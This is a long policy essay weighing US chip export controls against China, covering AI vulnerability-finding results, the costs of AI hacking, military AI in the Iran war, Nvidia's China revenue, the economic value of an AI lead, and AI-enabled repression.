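By 22 May Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join the project.

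Nobody outside these companies can count how many of their flaws they have fixed, but there are signs that well-staffed companies worked fast. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Commercial products contain a lot of it. Anthropic searched this software itself and publishes running totals. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith (2026)) gives most of the May figures, and the November figures come from the same dashboard (Anthropic (2026)).

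| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Critics think even this is flattering. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, just 15 of them since September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 possible flaws. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, and its count is probably too low. The 217 are entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, whereas the 629 include every flaw for which the maintainers have published a patch, whether or not they replied to the report (KIberblick, *Glasswing*, 2026). The larger total was 421 in September (Garrity, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026), so it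 grew by 208 in the two months for which VulnCheck counted 15.

Patching is still slow. The number of reported but unpatched flaws tripled between May and November, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Some of these aren't real, because many projects agreed to take reports that no person had checked. The maintainers of curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and rated another six as minor. Claude also exaggerates how serious flaws are. Garrity found that, among flaws graded by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical and maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. In June the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that something was "fishy" about the data and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details.

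People are the bottleneck in checking and patching software flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws by October and checked about 6,000. A serious flaw then takes two weeks to patch on average, and users are protected only once they install the patch. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send fewer reports. AI can't yet reliably remove this bottleneck. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six complex flaws and found that the models seldom closed every route of attack without changing how the program worked.

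It is hard to tell how many attacks the head start prevented. By November attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck concludes that the danger was exaggerated, but attackers would also have used few of the flaws if the patches had arrived in time. Anthropic had marked two findings as duplicates in September and more than 1,600 by November, so separate searches often turn up the same flaws. A Chinese model would presumably find many of them too, which supports the case for patching.

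Chip policy should be judged by the value of an additional month of lead, since the United States would probably have some lead without export controls. From September to November, maintainers patched about 25 of the flaws Anthropic had found in open-source software each week. At that pace, another month would add roughly 100 patches, against a backlog of 4,500. A company like Microsoft could do far more with the month. But for open-source software, paying more people to check and patch flaws might well improve security more than anything the Commerce Department could do to Moonshot's chip supply.

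### A thousand hackers or a million

Patel's second argument still applies now that China has caught up with Mythos. An AI hacker is much more dangerous if its owner can run a million copies instead of a thousand, and the number of copies depends on the chips available for inference, even when the weights are free to download.

How much the number of chips matters depends on the target. UK AISI put the cost of each successful attack by K3.1 Pro on a small, undefended network at about $42. If failed attempts cost as much and three in ten succeed, an intrusion costs about $140. At the late-November rental price of a B300, $140 rents one chip for less than 20 hours, so a thousand chips could break into more than 1,200 such networks a day. China has the equivalent of millions of older chips, so compute hardly limits what it can do to these networks.

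Against a harder target, the number of attempts matters more. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 10 percent with ten attempts and 63 percent with a hundred. Ten times the compute therefore makes a break-in about six times as likely. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, because defenders can notice the early failures and block later attempts. But an attacker with many copies can also attack thousands of hard targets at once.

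Defenders also need copies, to search their own code and watch their networks. American companies have far more chips than Chinese hackers do, though this helps only if they use them for defence. Withholding chips from China preserves that advantage even after Chinese models catch up. This is arguably a better reason for controls than the time gained for patching, which disappears when the next Chinese model comes out.

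### Huang's reply

Huang told Patel that Anthropic had trained Mythos on "fairly mundane capacity", and that China has this capacity in abundance. He said Chinese companies could make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together, because China has plenty of electricity and Huawei was already shipping millions of chips. He thought China had long since passed the amount of compute that worried Patel. But he agreed that the United States should stay ahead, and that it would be bad for a Chinese developer to get to the next Mythos first.

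Huang was largely right about training. Six months later Moonshot had a comparable model, though it may not have trained it on Chinese chips, since it relies heavily on compute rented abroad. He was less convincing about quantity, given how far Huawei's output falls short of America's. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* describes his claims about Chinese chip factories as his biggest exaggeration. It also rejects the idea of a threshold, because armed forces and spies, like everyone else, can always use more compute.

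Huang proposed that American and Chinese researchers talk and agree on what not to use AI for. ChinaTalk calls this "willfully naïve". By its account, the limits on hacking that President Obama tried to negotiate with Xi Jinping held for perhaps three months, and Chinese hackers have since been found in American power grids, water utilities, ports and pipelines. An agreement about AI hacking would also be hard to verify, because the same search can find a flaw whether the searcher wants to patch it or exploit it.

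Beijing does have something to gain from talks. In September Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chen didn't accuse anyone of using them against China. But while American companies are patching, American spies could use the same models to break into Chinese systems, and Chinese defenders have to wait for a comparable model of their own. So Beijing probably sees danger in a lead that Washington regards as time to prepare.

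The United States could withhold chips from China and still discuss attacks on hospitals or power stations with it, though Huang thinks treating China as an enemy makes such talks less likely.

### AI in the war on Iran

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was the largest public test of military AI. Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). ChinaTalk says the use of AI in targeting and logistics made an unprecedented air campaign possible.

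Speed also has drawbacks. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). The Pentagon had not published any findings by late November. If the reports are right, newer data and an officer who listened to the warnings would have helped more than a better model.

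The campaign is weak evidence of what a six-month lead is worth. Iran was many years behind the United States in air power and had no comparable AI, so it's hard to separate what Maven contributed from what American aircraft would have achieved anyway. The United States also didn't have exclusive use of such a model for long. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). By summer, anyone could download a Chinese model that did about as well as February's best Claude on UK AISI's short hacking tasks. Those tasks don't test targeting, but China's usual lag of seven or eight months suggests that it had an equivalent for most purposes by autumn.

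Feith's two other examples of what he calls personalised warfare are Israel's strikes on dozens of Iranian military and nuclear leaders in 2025 and Ukraine's drone attack on bombers deep inside Russia. In both cases the attackers had to know where particular people or aircraft were, which no language model can work out without spies, satellites or intercepted messages.

### Which military uses need the best chips

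The AI inside a weapon has to be small. Running at its full 700 watts, an H200 would drain a 100-watt-hour drone battery in under nine minutes, not counting the power needed to fly. A drone that recognises tanks instead uses a compact model on a cheap, low-power chip. Training such a model takes a tiny fraction of the compute that goes into a frontier model, so export controls on data-centre chips barely affect it.

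Targeting and logistics run in data centres, but they probably don't need many chips either. Suppose a system processes 10 million tokens (fragments of text or images) of intelligence about each of 1,000 targets a day, or 10 billion tokens in total. A server with eight H200s that processes 10,000 tokens a second can process 864 million a day, so 12 servers, or 96 chips, would be enough. Constant video from thousands of drones would need many more chips, though still far fewer than a frontier developer uses.

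Designing nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles takes a lot of computing power, but of a different kind from AI. Physical simulations usually need 64-bit arithmetic, and the H200 is dozens of times faster at this than the H20. Approving the H200 may therefore have helped Chinese weapons designers more than its TPP suggests. But they have alternatives to American chips. China's Sunway TaihuLight, which used Chinese processors, was the world's fastest supercomputer in 2016 and 2017.

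Frontier compute matters most for large-scale hacking and for AI that does weapons research itself. The second is still mostly a prospect.

The Chinese military wants Nvidia's chips. Feith cites a Reuters report that the buyers of Super Micro's servers included two universities close to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), although both were on the Entity List. ChinaTalk disputes Huang's claim that China's armed forces don't need Nvidia chips or American technology, saying that two CSET researchers, Sam Bresnick and Cole McFaul, can find the PLA's purchase orders for Nvidia hardware with a Google search. These orders show a preference for Nvidia, but not that Huawei's chips would have been inadequate. Neither example shows how many Nvidia chips the military has or what it does with them.

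This makes it hard to justify the controls as a way of keeping chips from the PLA in particular. If a targeting system needs a hundred chips and smugglers have brought in hundreds of thousands, the PLA will get the hundred it needs. Controls can at most restrict uses that need tens of thousands of chips. For those uses, it makes little difference whether the first buyer is a university or an internet company, because the Chinese government could requisition the chips in a war.

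### How fast armies adopt new models

A lead in models becomes a military lead only once soldiers are using the models. Suppose American models are six months ahead, but the American armed forces take two years to put a new model into service and the Chinese take one. Chinese soldiers would then be using AI six months more advanced than the Americans'. The United States has an advantage in military use that has nothing to do with chips, since the Pentagon started its Maven AI programme in 2017 and has used it in wars. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has less combat data and less practice in acting on its software's recommendations.

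ChinaTalk argues that new military technology is most effective when it first appears, and that an early advantage in software fades quickly. Armed forces can respond to AI hacking by cutting important systems off from the internet and using hardwired communications. A lead of a few months would therefore be most useful in the opening days of a war, before the other side adapts. In a longer war, the number of missiles and drones each country can build would matter more, and China's factories would give it a considerable advantage.

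## What the leader gains economically, and what others gain too

Leading in AI has made several American companies and their shareholders extremely rich. It has done much less for the American economy as a whole, and much of AI's value goes to the people who use it, wherever they live. Slowing China's developers therefore adds little to American incomes by itself. Nvidia also argues that America will lose its lead in chips if it gives up the Chinese market. This may prove right in the long run, but the argument is weak while Nvidia can't make enough chips for its other customers.

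### How leading could pay

A developer with the best model can charge more for it until a competitor matches it. So far, though, the clearest profits have gone to Nvidia, which supplies chips to the developers. It made $65.3 billion of net income on $115.8 billion of revenue in the quarter that ended in October. The Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) writes in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that seven companies have accounted for roughly 40 percent of the growth in the US stock market's value since ChatGPT came out.

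Companies that use the best models could also gain by getting them early. An American drug company might find a new treatment before its foreign competitors do, and spend the profits on finding the next one. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, notes that AI already appears to be speeding up research and development in general. If early gains fund later ones, the benefits of a short lead could outlast the lead itself.

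A leader can also set standards. Programmers have written software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, for almost two decades, so a company that wants to sell a different chip has to persuade them to adapt their code. Nvidia can therefore charge more than the hardware alone would justify.

A country whose banks and hospitals depend on American models has a reason to avoid disputes with the United States, which could cut off its access. The US government showed that it had this power in June, when it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos. But using the power also gives other countries a reason to find a second supplier, or to download an open model that no foreign government can switch off, so a supplier gains most from other countries' dependence if it rarely threatens them.

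### What the boom has added to American output

The United States now spends about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, on data centres and the equipment inside them. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the boom. He found building data centres had raised American GDP by only about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026. The stock market boom that came with it roughly doubled the effect, to 0.6 percent, because people who feel richer spend more.

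The effect is small mainly because most of the equipment comes from abroad. GDP measures what a country produces, so a $100,000 server from Taiwan adds $100,000 to investment and subtracts $100,000 as an import. Spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, and Furman assumed that 75 percent of the extra spending went on imports. That leaves about 0.3 percent of GDP, or roughly $100 billion a year, for American builders and manufacturers. Including the stock market effect brings the total to roughly $200 billion.

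*Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported a much more dramatic estimate a year earlier. Furman calculated that the American economy would barely have grown in the first half of 2025 without investment in information technology. His calculation simply subtracted that investment, apparently without removing the imports that came with it, and did not account for the faster growth that lower interest rates might have brought to other industries. The 2026 simulation is a better guide to the boom's effects.

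The simulation's estimate could still be too low. Furman warns in *What If?* that the Fed's model tends to produce small responses to any change. The simulation also leaves out any increase in productivity, which most economists expect to be the source of AI's lasting benefits. Furman sees signs of such an increase but calls them "debatable and not large".

None of this measures the value of being ahead. A country that filled its data centres with chips to run the world's second-best models would get the same boost from construction. The stock market effect depends more on leading, since investors might pay less for American AI companies if Chinese ones overtook them. That effect could also disappear. In Furman's simulation, the end of both booms would take about half a percentage point off growth the following year, which is painful but well short of a recession.

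### Why others share the gain

Innovators usually keep little of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that they had kept about 2 percent of it since the Second World War and consumers had received most of the rest. AI developers may keep more, because so few companies can afford to train a frontier model. But even if they kept 20 percent, most of the benefit would go to users, many of them outside the United States.

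Competition quickly erodes a developer's pricing power. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls by about half in eight months (3^(8/12) is about 2.1). A Chinese developer that matches an American model eight months after its release can therefore run its version with about half the compute the American model needed at launch, and by then the American company must have something better to sell.

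Other American companies usually catch up with the leading American company sooner than Chinese companies do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would compete on price even if China had no AI industry, so withholding chips from China protects their profits less than the size of the AI market might suggest.

Open models put more pressure on prices, but few Americans use them. According to Carollo and colleagues, fewer than 6 percent of American consumers who use AI use open models, and a similarly small share of businesses in one payments dataset pay for the platforms associated with them. Open models have gained a much larger share of use on services that direct customers to the cheapest suitable model. These services' customers tend to use AI heavily, so others may follow them. For now, most Americans seem willing to pay for the leading closed models or to use them free.

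The benefits of having good AI are different from the benefits of having better AI than China, and Furman's forecast gives a rough idea of the difference. In July he told Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet, that he expected AI to help raise American productivity growth from 1.5 percent a year to about 2.5 percent, not to the 10 percent that some in Silicon Valley hope for. Suppose China got the same extra percentage point eight months later. Chinese output would then be about 0.7 percent lower than without the delay, and the gap would not grow. If export controls caused three of those eight months, they would lower Chinese output by about 0.25 percent.

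American output would be almost the same either way, because slowing down Moonshot doesn't make Claude better at accounting. It may help American companies win some customers, but it may also deprive Americans of cheap Chinese models. An official who cares about relative power could reasonably count China's 0.25 percent as a benefit, but one who only wants Americans to be richer should leave it out.

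This estimate would be much too low if AI progress accelerated sharply. If AI added ten percentage points to annual growth, an eight-month delay would reduce China's output by almost 7 percent. As with military dominance, the economic value of a lead depends heavily on how fast one expects AI to improve.

### Jeffrey Ding on inventing and spreading

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that past industrial revolutions rewarded the countries that spread new technologies throughout their economies, which weren't always the countries that invented them. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to focus on who has the best technology.

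The more familiar theory is that a country rises by dominating a new industry and taking most of its early profits. Ding's theory is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which keep improving, spread widely and lead to further inventions. These technologies often take decades to pay off, because factories and offices have to reorganise to use them. By then, the original invention is usually available to everyone. Ding argues that a country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to local uses, more than it needs a few brilliant inventors.

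Ding's main American example is the Second Industrial Revolution, in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when the United States overtook Britain as the leading industrial economy. It did so even though Germany had the best chemical industry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes, and British inventors had developed some of the main steelmaking processes. He credits machine tools, which American manufacturers used to make identical, interchangeable parts. The methods spread from guns to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. American colleges trained many mechanical engineers, and common standards for parts such as screws made it easier for one industry to borrow from another.

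The United States also had cheap raw materials and a huge domestic market, and there have been only a few industrial revolutions to compare, so it's hard to say how much of its rise came from training engineers. But the example shows that a country can lead a glamorous new industry, as Germany did, and still lose the wider economic contest.

Unlike machine tools, AI might help businesses adopt it. A factory that adopted new machines in 1890 needed engineers who understood them, and those engineers couldn't be copied. If an AI system can study a company's procedures, write the software and train the staff, the country with the best model could also have the most capable engineers. Ding's theory would be a poor guide in that case. The theory also describes how countries become rich over decades, which doesn't help a government that fears a cyberattack next year.

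Ding has argued that China suffers from a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is much better at producing new technology than at getting ordinary companies to use it. Yet people often cite him to suggest that China will win by putting AI to work while America pursues superintelligence.

### Which country is using AI more

Carollo and colleagues report that AI use is growing rapidly among American companies, but most still use it lightly or not at all. Its effect on national productivity appears small so far, they find, and the recent rise in productivity growth probably has older causes.

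Furman divides companies into three groups. Some have lost productivity because they hired people to work out how to use AI and haven't yet succeeded. Most aren't using it on a large scale. Perhaps 10 percent have worked out how to use it and gained a lot. He told Yicai that he would be optimistic even if models stopped improving, because companies use only a small fraction of what existing models can do. If so, getting the other 90 percent of companies to use last year's models well might help the American economy more than extending the US lead in AI by a few months.

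Good evidence about Chinese companies is scarcer. China's official internet statistics agency counted 515 million users of generative AI in mid-2025, more than a third of the population, but personal use, such as asking a chatbot for recipes, doesn't make a factory more productive. The government's "AI Plus" plan aims for 70 percent use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. This target shows how much officials care about adoption, but it also gives companies an incentive to report that they are meeting it.

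China's lead in robots also looks smaller when measured per factory worker. China installed almost nine times as many industrial robots as the United States in 2024, but on a broad count it also has about eight times as many factory workers, so the number of new robots per worker was similar. On narrower counts of the Chinese workforce, China is ahead. It has more factories in which to try out AI and more companies that make robots, but it isn't clear that a typical Chinese factory is more automated than an American one.

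People sometimes cite Ding's argument against chip controls, on the grounds that a lead in models matters little, but someone who accepts it could also support tight controls on inference chips such as the H20. Using AI takes chips too, so if Chinese developers can't get enough compute to serve their customers, Chinese hospitals and offices will adopt AI more slowly. The controls would have a limited effect, because many companies need only small models that run on older or Chinese hardware.

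### Huang's case for selling chips

Jensen Huang thinks both Ding's critics and many of the officials behind the controls pay too much attention to models. He describes AI as a five-layer cake, with energy at the bottom and applications at the top. In the interview with Patel, he asked why the government would make the chip layer lose an entire market to help the model layer, and said America should try to win all five layers.

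His main argument is about developers. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025), he describes a feedback loop:

1. More people own Nvidia's chips.
2. More developers write software for them, because it will reach more users.
3. The software makes the chips more useful.
4. More people buy the chips.

Huang says half of the world's AI developers are in China, and that they will write software for Huawei's chips if they can't get Nvidia's. That software would then attract more users and developers to Huawei. Since Chinese companies publish many of the best open models, he expects the effects to spread abroad. A company in India or Kenya that downloads a Chinese model might find that it runs best on Chinese chips, and buy those. He told Patel it would be a "horrible outcome" for America if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first.

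Chip sales in China would also help pay for research and jobs and raise tax revenue. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that the Chinese market was worth about $50 billion a year. He said the ban on the H20 had cost Nvidia $15 billion in sales and the US government perhaps $3 billion in taxes.

Huang has an obvious financial interest here. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of boosting Nvidia's profits for years by putting national security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, disagreed with how Huang measured success in the race, saying it "is not simply about market share."

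In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) is more cautious than he was with Patel. He repeats that the world's AI infrastructure should use American technology, and adds that America should always get the most advanced chips first and be able to get more of them than anyone else. He doesn't directly ask for permission to sell to China. Supporters of the controls could accept both principles and disagree with him only about whether "the world" should include China.

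### What Nvidia has actually earned in China

Nvidia's annual accounts show how much the Chinese market has been worth to it. The figures below include Hong Kong and come from edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, which reproduces the company's filing.

| Year ending | Revenue from China | Total revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
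| January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |

The numbers are imprecise. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) explains that Nvidia now assigns revenue according to where its direct customer is headquartered, not where the products are shipped. A Chinese company's purchases for a data centre in Malaysia can therefore count as Chinese revenue, while servers it buys through a Taiwanese manufacturer may not. The totals also include products other than AI chips.

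Nvidia's sales figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that export controls drove it out of China in 2022. Its Chinese revenue doubled in the year to January 2025, after the Biden administration had tightened the rules twice, because it could still sell the H20. Over the same period its share of the market was falling, from 90 percent or more before 2023, as Chinese chipmakers grew. Revenue fell only after Washington blocked the H20 and Beijing discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says America is conceding the market, but China's government has also been pushing Nvidia out.

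Losing these sales hasn't visibly hurt Nvidia. Its Chinese revenue fell by $5.4 billion in the year to January 2026, but its total revenue rose by $85 billion. The $50 billion that Huang mentioned was twice what Nvidia had earned in its best year in China, so it was presumably an estimate of what the market could become.

The claim that Chinese sales pay for American research is weaker still. In the latest quarter, Nvidia's operating expenses, which include all of its research, were $9.2 billion, while it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. Nvidia evidently has more money than it can usefully spend on research, so additional profits from China would probably go mostly to its shareholders.

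A better version of the argument is that Nvidia's sales would take research money away from Huawei, which needs it more. But they wouldn't take much until Huawei has enough factories to meet Chinese demand.

### Whether developers stay with the chips they learn on

Patel pointed out that the best American laboratories already use several kinds of chip. Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and Google relies mostly on TPUs. So arguably two of the three best models in the world at the time, Claude and Gemini, came from developers who trained on chips other than Nvidia's. He asked why Chinese laboratories that had learned on Nvidia's chips couldn't switch to Huawei's if American laboratories could switch.

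Huang replied that Anthropic was a special case and that moving a model to different chips takes a lot of work. He said Nvidia's engineers often make a lab's model run 50 percent faster, and sometimes two or three times as fast, because they know the chips best. Most companies can't do this work themselves and want a model that runs well immediately.

He is probably right about most companies, but the dispute over China is mainly about a few large developers with excellent engineers. They can afford to support two kinds of chip, and the Chinese government gives them good reason to do so. AI may also make switching easier for everyone. As Patel suggested, writing fast code for a new chip is the kind of task AI learns well, because a computer can check whether the code works and measure how fast it runs.

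Patel also asked about Tesla and Apple, which sold excellent cars and phones in China for years without keeping customers loyal or stopping Chinese competitors from catching up. Huang answered that computing is different because rewriting years of software is much harder than buying another brand of car. He mentioned x86, the design behind most PC processors, which has survived for decades partly for this reason. x86 is a good example of lock-in, but it never faced a government as determined as China's to replace it.

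Another of Huang's examples is poor. He told Patel that policies like the chip controls had pushed the American telecommunications industry out of most of the world. But Lucent, once the leading American maker of telephone equipment, lost its independence in 2006 after the dotcom crash and a series of business mistakes, years before the United States imposed its main restrictions on Huawei.

Whether lock-in is weak or strong, it doesn't clearly favour selling chips today. If developers can switch easily, selling them Nvidia chips won't keep them on American technology for long. If switching is hard, Nvidia would gain more by keeping the developers it still has, but it would struggle to win back those that have already moved to Huawei. The case for selling is therefore strongest for Chinese companies that have not yet switched, and their number is probably falling.

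Nvidia chips good enough to hold the Chinese market would also help Chinese AI. Huang said that customers prefer Nvidia because its chips are easier to program, but a chip that saves a developer's engineers months of work helps that developer compete, whatever the chip's TPP. He acknowledged that America would be sending China compute, and thought the benefits were worth it.

### Winning customers in other countries

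Feith agrees with Huang that America should want the world to use its technology stack, but thinks selling chips to China would make this less likely. He argues that Chinese cloud and model companies would use American chips to build better products and sell them to third countries. Nvidia might gain while Microsoft, Google and OpenAI lose.

A bank in Indonesia might want an AI system for customer service. If Alibaba has plenty of Nvidia chips, it might offer the bank a cheap package of cloud computing and its own Qwen model, with only the chips coming from America. If Alibaba is short of compute, the bank may buy the whole package from an American company, which also runs it largely on American chips. In that case, refusing to sell Alibaba the chips would do more for American market share than selling them.

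Feith gives no figures for how often this happens. His argument holds only if a lack of chips keeps Chinese cloud companies from expanding abroad, which seems plausible given how many Chinese developers complain about shortages. The argument is less convincing for open models, because the Indonesian bank can download Qwen and run it on a local company's servers. Alibaba can then supply the model without needing more chips, and Nvidia can still supply the chips for those servers.

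Huang's fear that Chinese models will increase demand for Chinese chips can be tested in a similar way. For the Indonesian bank to choose Huawei, Huawei's chips would have to run the model more cheaply than Nvidia's. Patel argued that this was unlikely, because Huawei is stuck with older manufacturing methods while Nvidia moves to new ones. Huang replied that good design matters more than manufacturing, and said that most of the improvement between Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations had come from design. That is a fair point, but Nvidia can benefit from better design as much as Huawei can. Huawei also can't export many chips while it is unable to meet demand in China.

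Subsidies could change the result. If Beijing paid for data centres in poorer countries, governments there might accept slower chips, much as many of them bought Huawei's cheap telephone networks. This is the most realistic way for Huang's prediction to come true, but it requires spare Chinese chips and probably won't happen on a large scale for several years.

### When every chip has another buyer

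Huang asked Patel to admit that "any marginal sales for the American technology industry is beneficial". Huang was assuming that the sales are additional. When Nvidia can't meet demand, selling a chip to China means another customer doesn't get one.

Nvidia has been short of supply for most of the AI boom. Global News' *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B* (2026) reports that in August the company warned of memory component shortages while forecasting a 70 percent increase in revenue for the next fiscal year. Its commitments to buy from suppliers have since risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer. Huang says Nvidia doesn't raise its prices when chips are scarce and serves customers roughly in the order they order. A customer that misses out therefore has to wait, even if it would have paid more.

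If a chip would otherwise go to an American buyer at the same price, selling it to China earns Nvidia nothing extra. The government would collect its 25 percent charge, but American companies would have less compute. Suppose the United States has ten units of compute, China has one, and Nvidia sells China another half unit. If Nvidia can make additional chips for China, the American advantage falls from 10:1 to 6.7:1. If it diverts them from American buyers, the advantage falls to 6.3:1. Most of the change comes from China having more compute, but in the second case American users also lose 5 percent of theirs.

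The H200 is a particularly wasteful use of scarce memory. It has 141 gigabytes, while the newer B200 has about 190 gigabytes of the same type. The memory in 1,000 H200s could supply about 740 B200s, which together would have around 1.7 times as much TPP as the H200s. When memory is the bottleneck, making H200s for China means giving up more computing power elsewhere than those H200s provide.

If American customers no longer want the H200s that Nvidia has already made and is holding in its warehouses, selling them to China doesn't reduce the supply of chips those customers want. The same was true of the H20 in April 2025. Controls imposed suddenly, after a company has built the chips, cost it money, and in that case they cost Nvidia $4.5 billion.

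Huang told Patel that no shortage in the supply chain lasts longer than two or three years, because suppliers respond when they expect enough demand. If he is right, sales to China will mostly add to Nvidia's total sales again by about 2029, which will strengthen his economic argument. Nvidia may want to keep some Chinese customers until then, even if every sale to them means one fewer elsewhere, because those customers would be hard to win back. The US government has less reason to accept that tradeoff, because it would be giving up compute now, in years that many of its officials consider decisive, to protect a market that Beijing may close anyway.

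## Whether it matters which government leads

Anyone who values political freedom has reason to prefer an American lead in AI to a Chinese one, though the difference is probably smaller than it looks. China's government already uses AI to censor and monitor its people, and no election or independent court can stop it. But an American lead of a few months does little for people in China, whose government can repress them with less advanced models. AI could also free an American president or company from many of the checks that make an American lead preferable.

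### Repression without enforcers

Dictators need soldiers, police officers and censors to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse when the orders are cruel enough. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, argues that AI would remove this limit. The argument has four steps:

1. Rulers with powerful AI need very few people to watch, persuade or coerce everyone else.
2. A government that doesn't need people's cooperation is extremely hard to reform or overthrow.
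3. China's government is the likeliest to use AI this way, because it is second only to the United States in AI, is autocratic and already runs a high-tech surveillance state.
4. If it led in AI, it could dominate other countries or supply their rulers with the same tools.

Amodei imagines armed drones that follow every citizen, and software that reads all electronic messages and lists everyone who disagrees with the government. Feith calls this capability "personalized state power". A government could combine someone's voice recordings, movements, purchases and medical records to track or coerce that person. Feith fears that Beijing will use such systems without restraint and then export them.

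The historical evidence for the first two steps is mixed. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. But when General Xu Qinxian refused to lead troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, the Chinese Communist Party jailed him and found other officers to lead them. Human enforcers are an unreliable protection, though losing them would still make things worse.

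A one-party government with a 1 percent chance of losing power each year would have about a 40 percent chance of losing it within 50 years. If AI cut the yearly chance to 0.1 percent, the 50-year chance would drop to about 5 percent. But AI wouldn't stop leaders from dying or falling out with each other, and China's biggest change of course since 1949 came from inside the party after Mao's death.

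### Three different fears about China

Panickssery's *China Derangement Syndrome* divides the fear of a Chinese victory into three: China might take over the American government, it might become so rich and admired that other countries copy its system, or its regime might become too strong for anyone to overthrow. Amodei's point about enforcers mostly concerns the third. An American lead would do little to prevent that outcome, because at the usual lag Chinese police would get AI as good as America's about eight months later.

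Amodei recognises part of this problem. Even if no country could overpower the others, each could still repress its own people, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He wants democracies to become strong enough to contain autocracies and to use their intelligence services to weaken those governments from the inside. That is a much more aggressive aim than staying ahead, and many people who want America to win the race have never endorsed it.

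Chip controls could limit repression more directly, since it depends here on how much computing power China has. People speak about 16,000 words a day, or roughly 20,000 tokens, so transcripts of everything China's 1.4 billion people say would come to 28 trillion tokens a day. If a server with eight H200s processes 864 million tokens a day, processing all of them would take about 260,000 H200s, not counting the transcription. China had around 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so this would be expensive but possible. The police could also use far fewer chips by monitoring only people they already suspect, or by using a small model to filter what a larger one processes. Controls might therefore delay total surveillance, but they would hardly affect these more selective methods.

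The fear of conquest depends on whether AI can bring dominance and what China would do with it. Panickssery argues that China is unusually inward-looking. It has one foreign military base, in Djibouti, while the United States has more than 700. It spends 1.7 percent of GDP on its armed forces, half the American share. Panickssery goes too far in claiming that China has never covertly tried to overthrow a foreign government, because Mao's government armed communist insurgents in Burma. China also threatens to take Taiwan by force, though it doesn't regard Taiwan as a foreign country.

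A country's past restraint may also be a poor guide to how it would act if it suddenly became much stronger. Panickssery concedes that a European in 1895 could have dismissed American industrialisation because the United States had almost no army and rarely left its own continent. One reader replied that if China alone had superintelligence and could take over the world with almost no effort or loss, it obviously would. That may be right, but the same argument would apply to many governments, including some elected ones.

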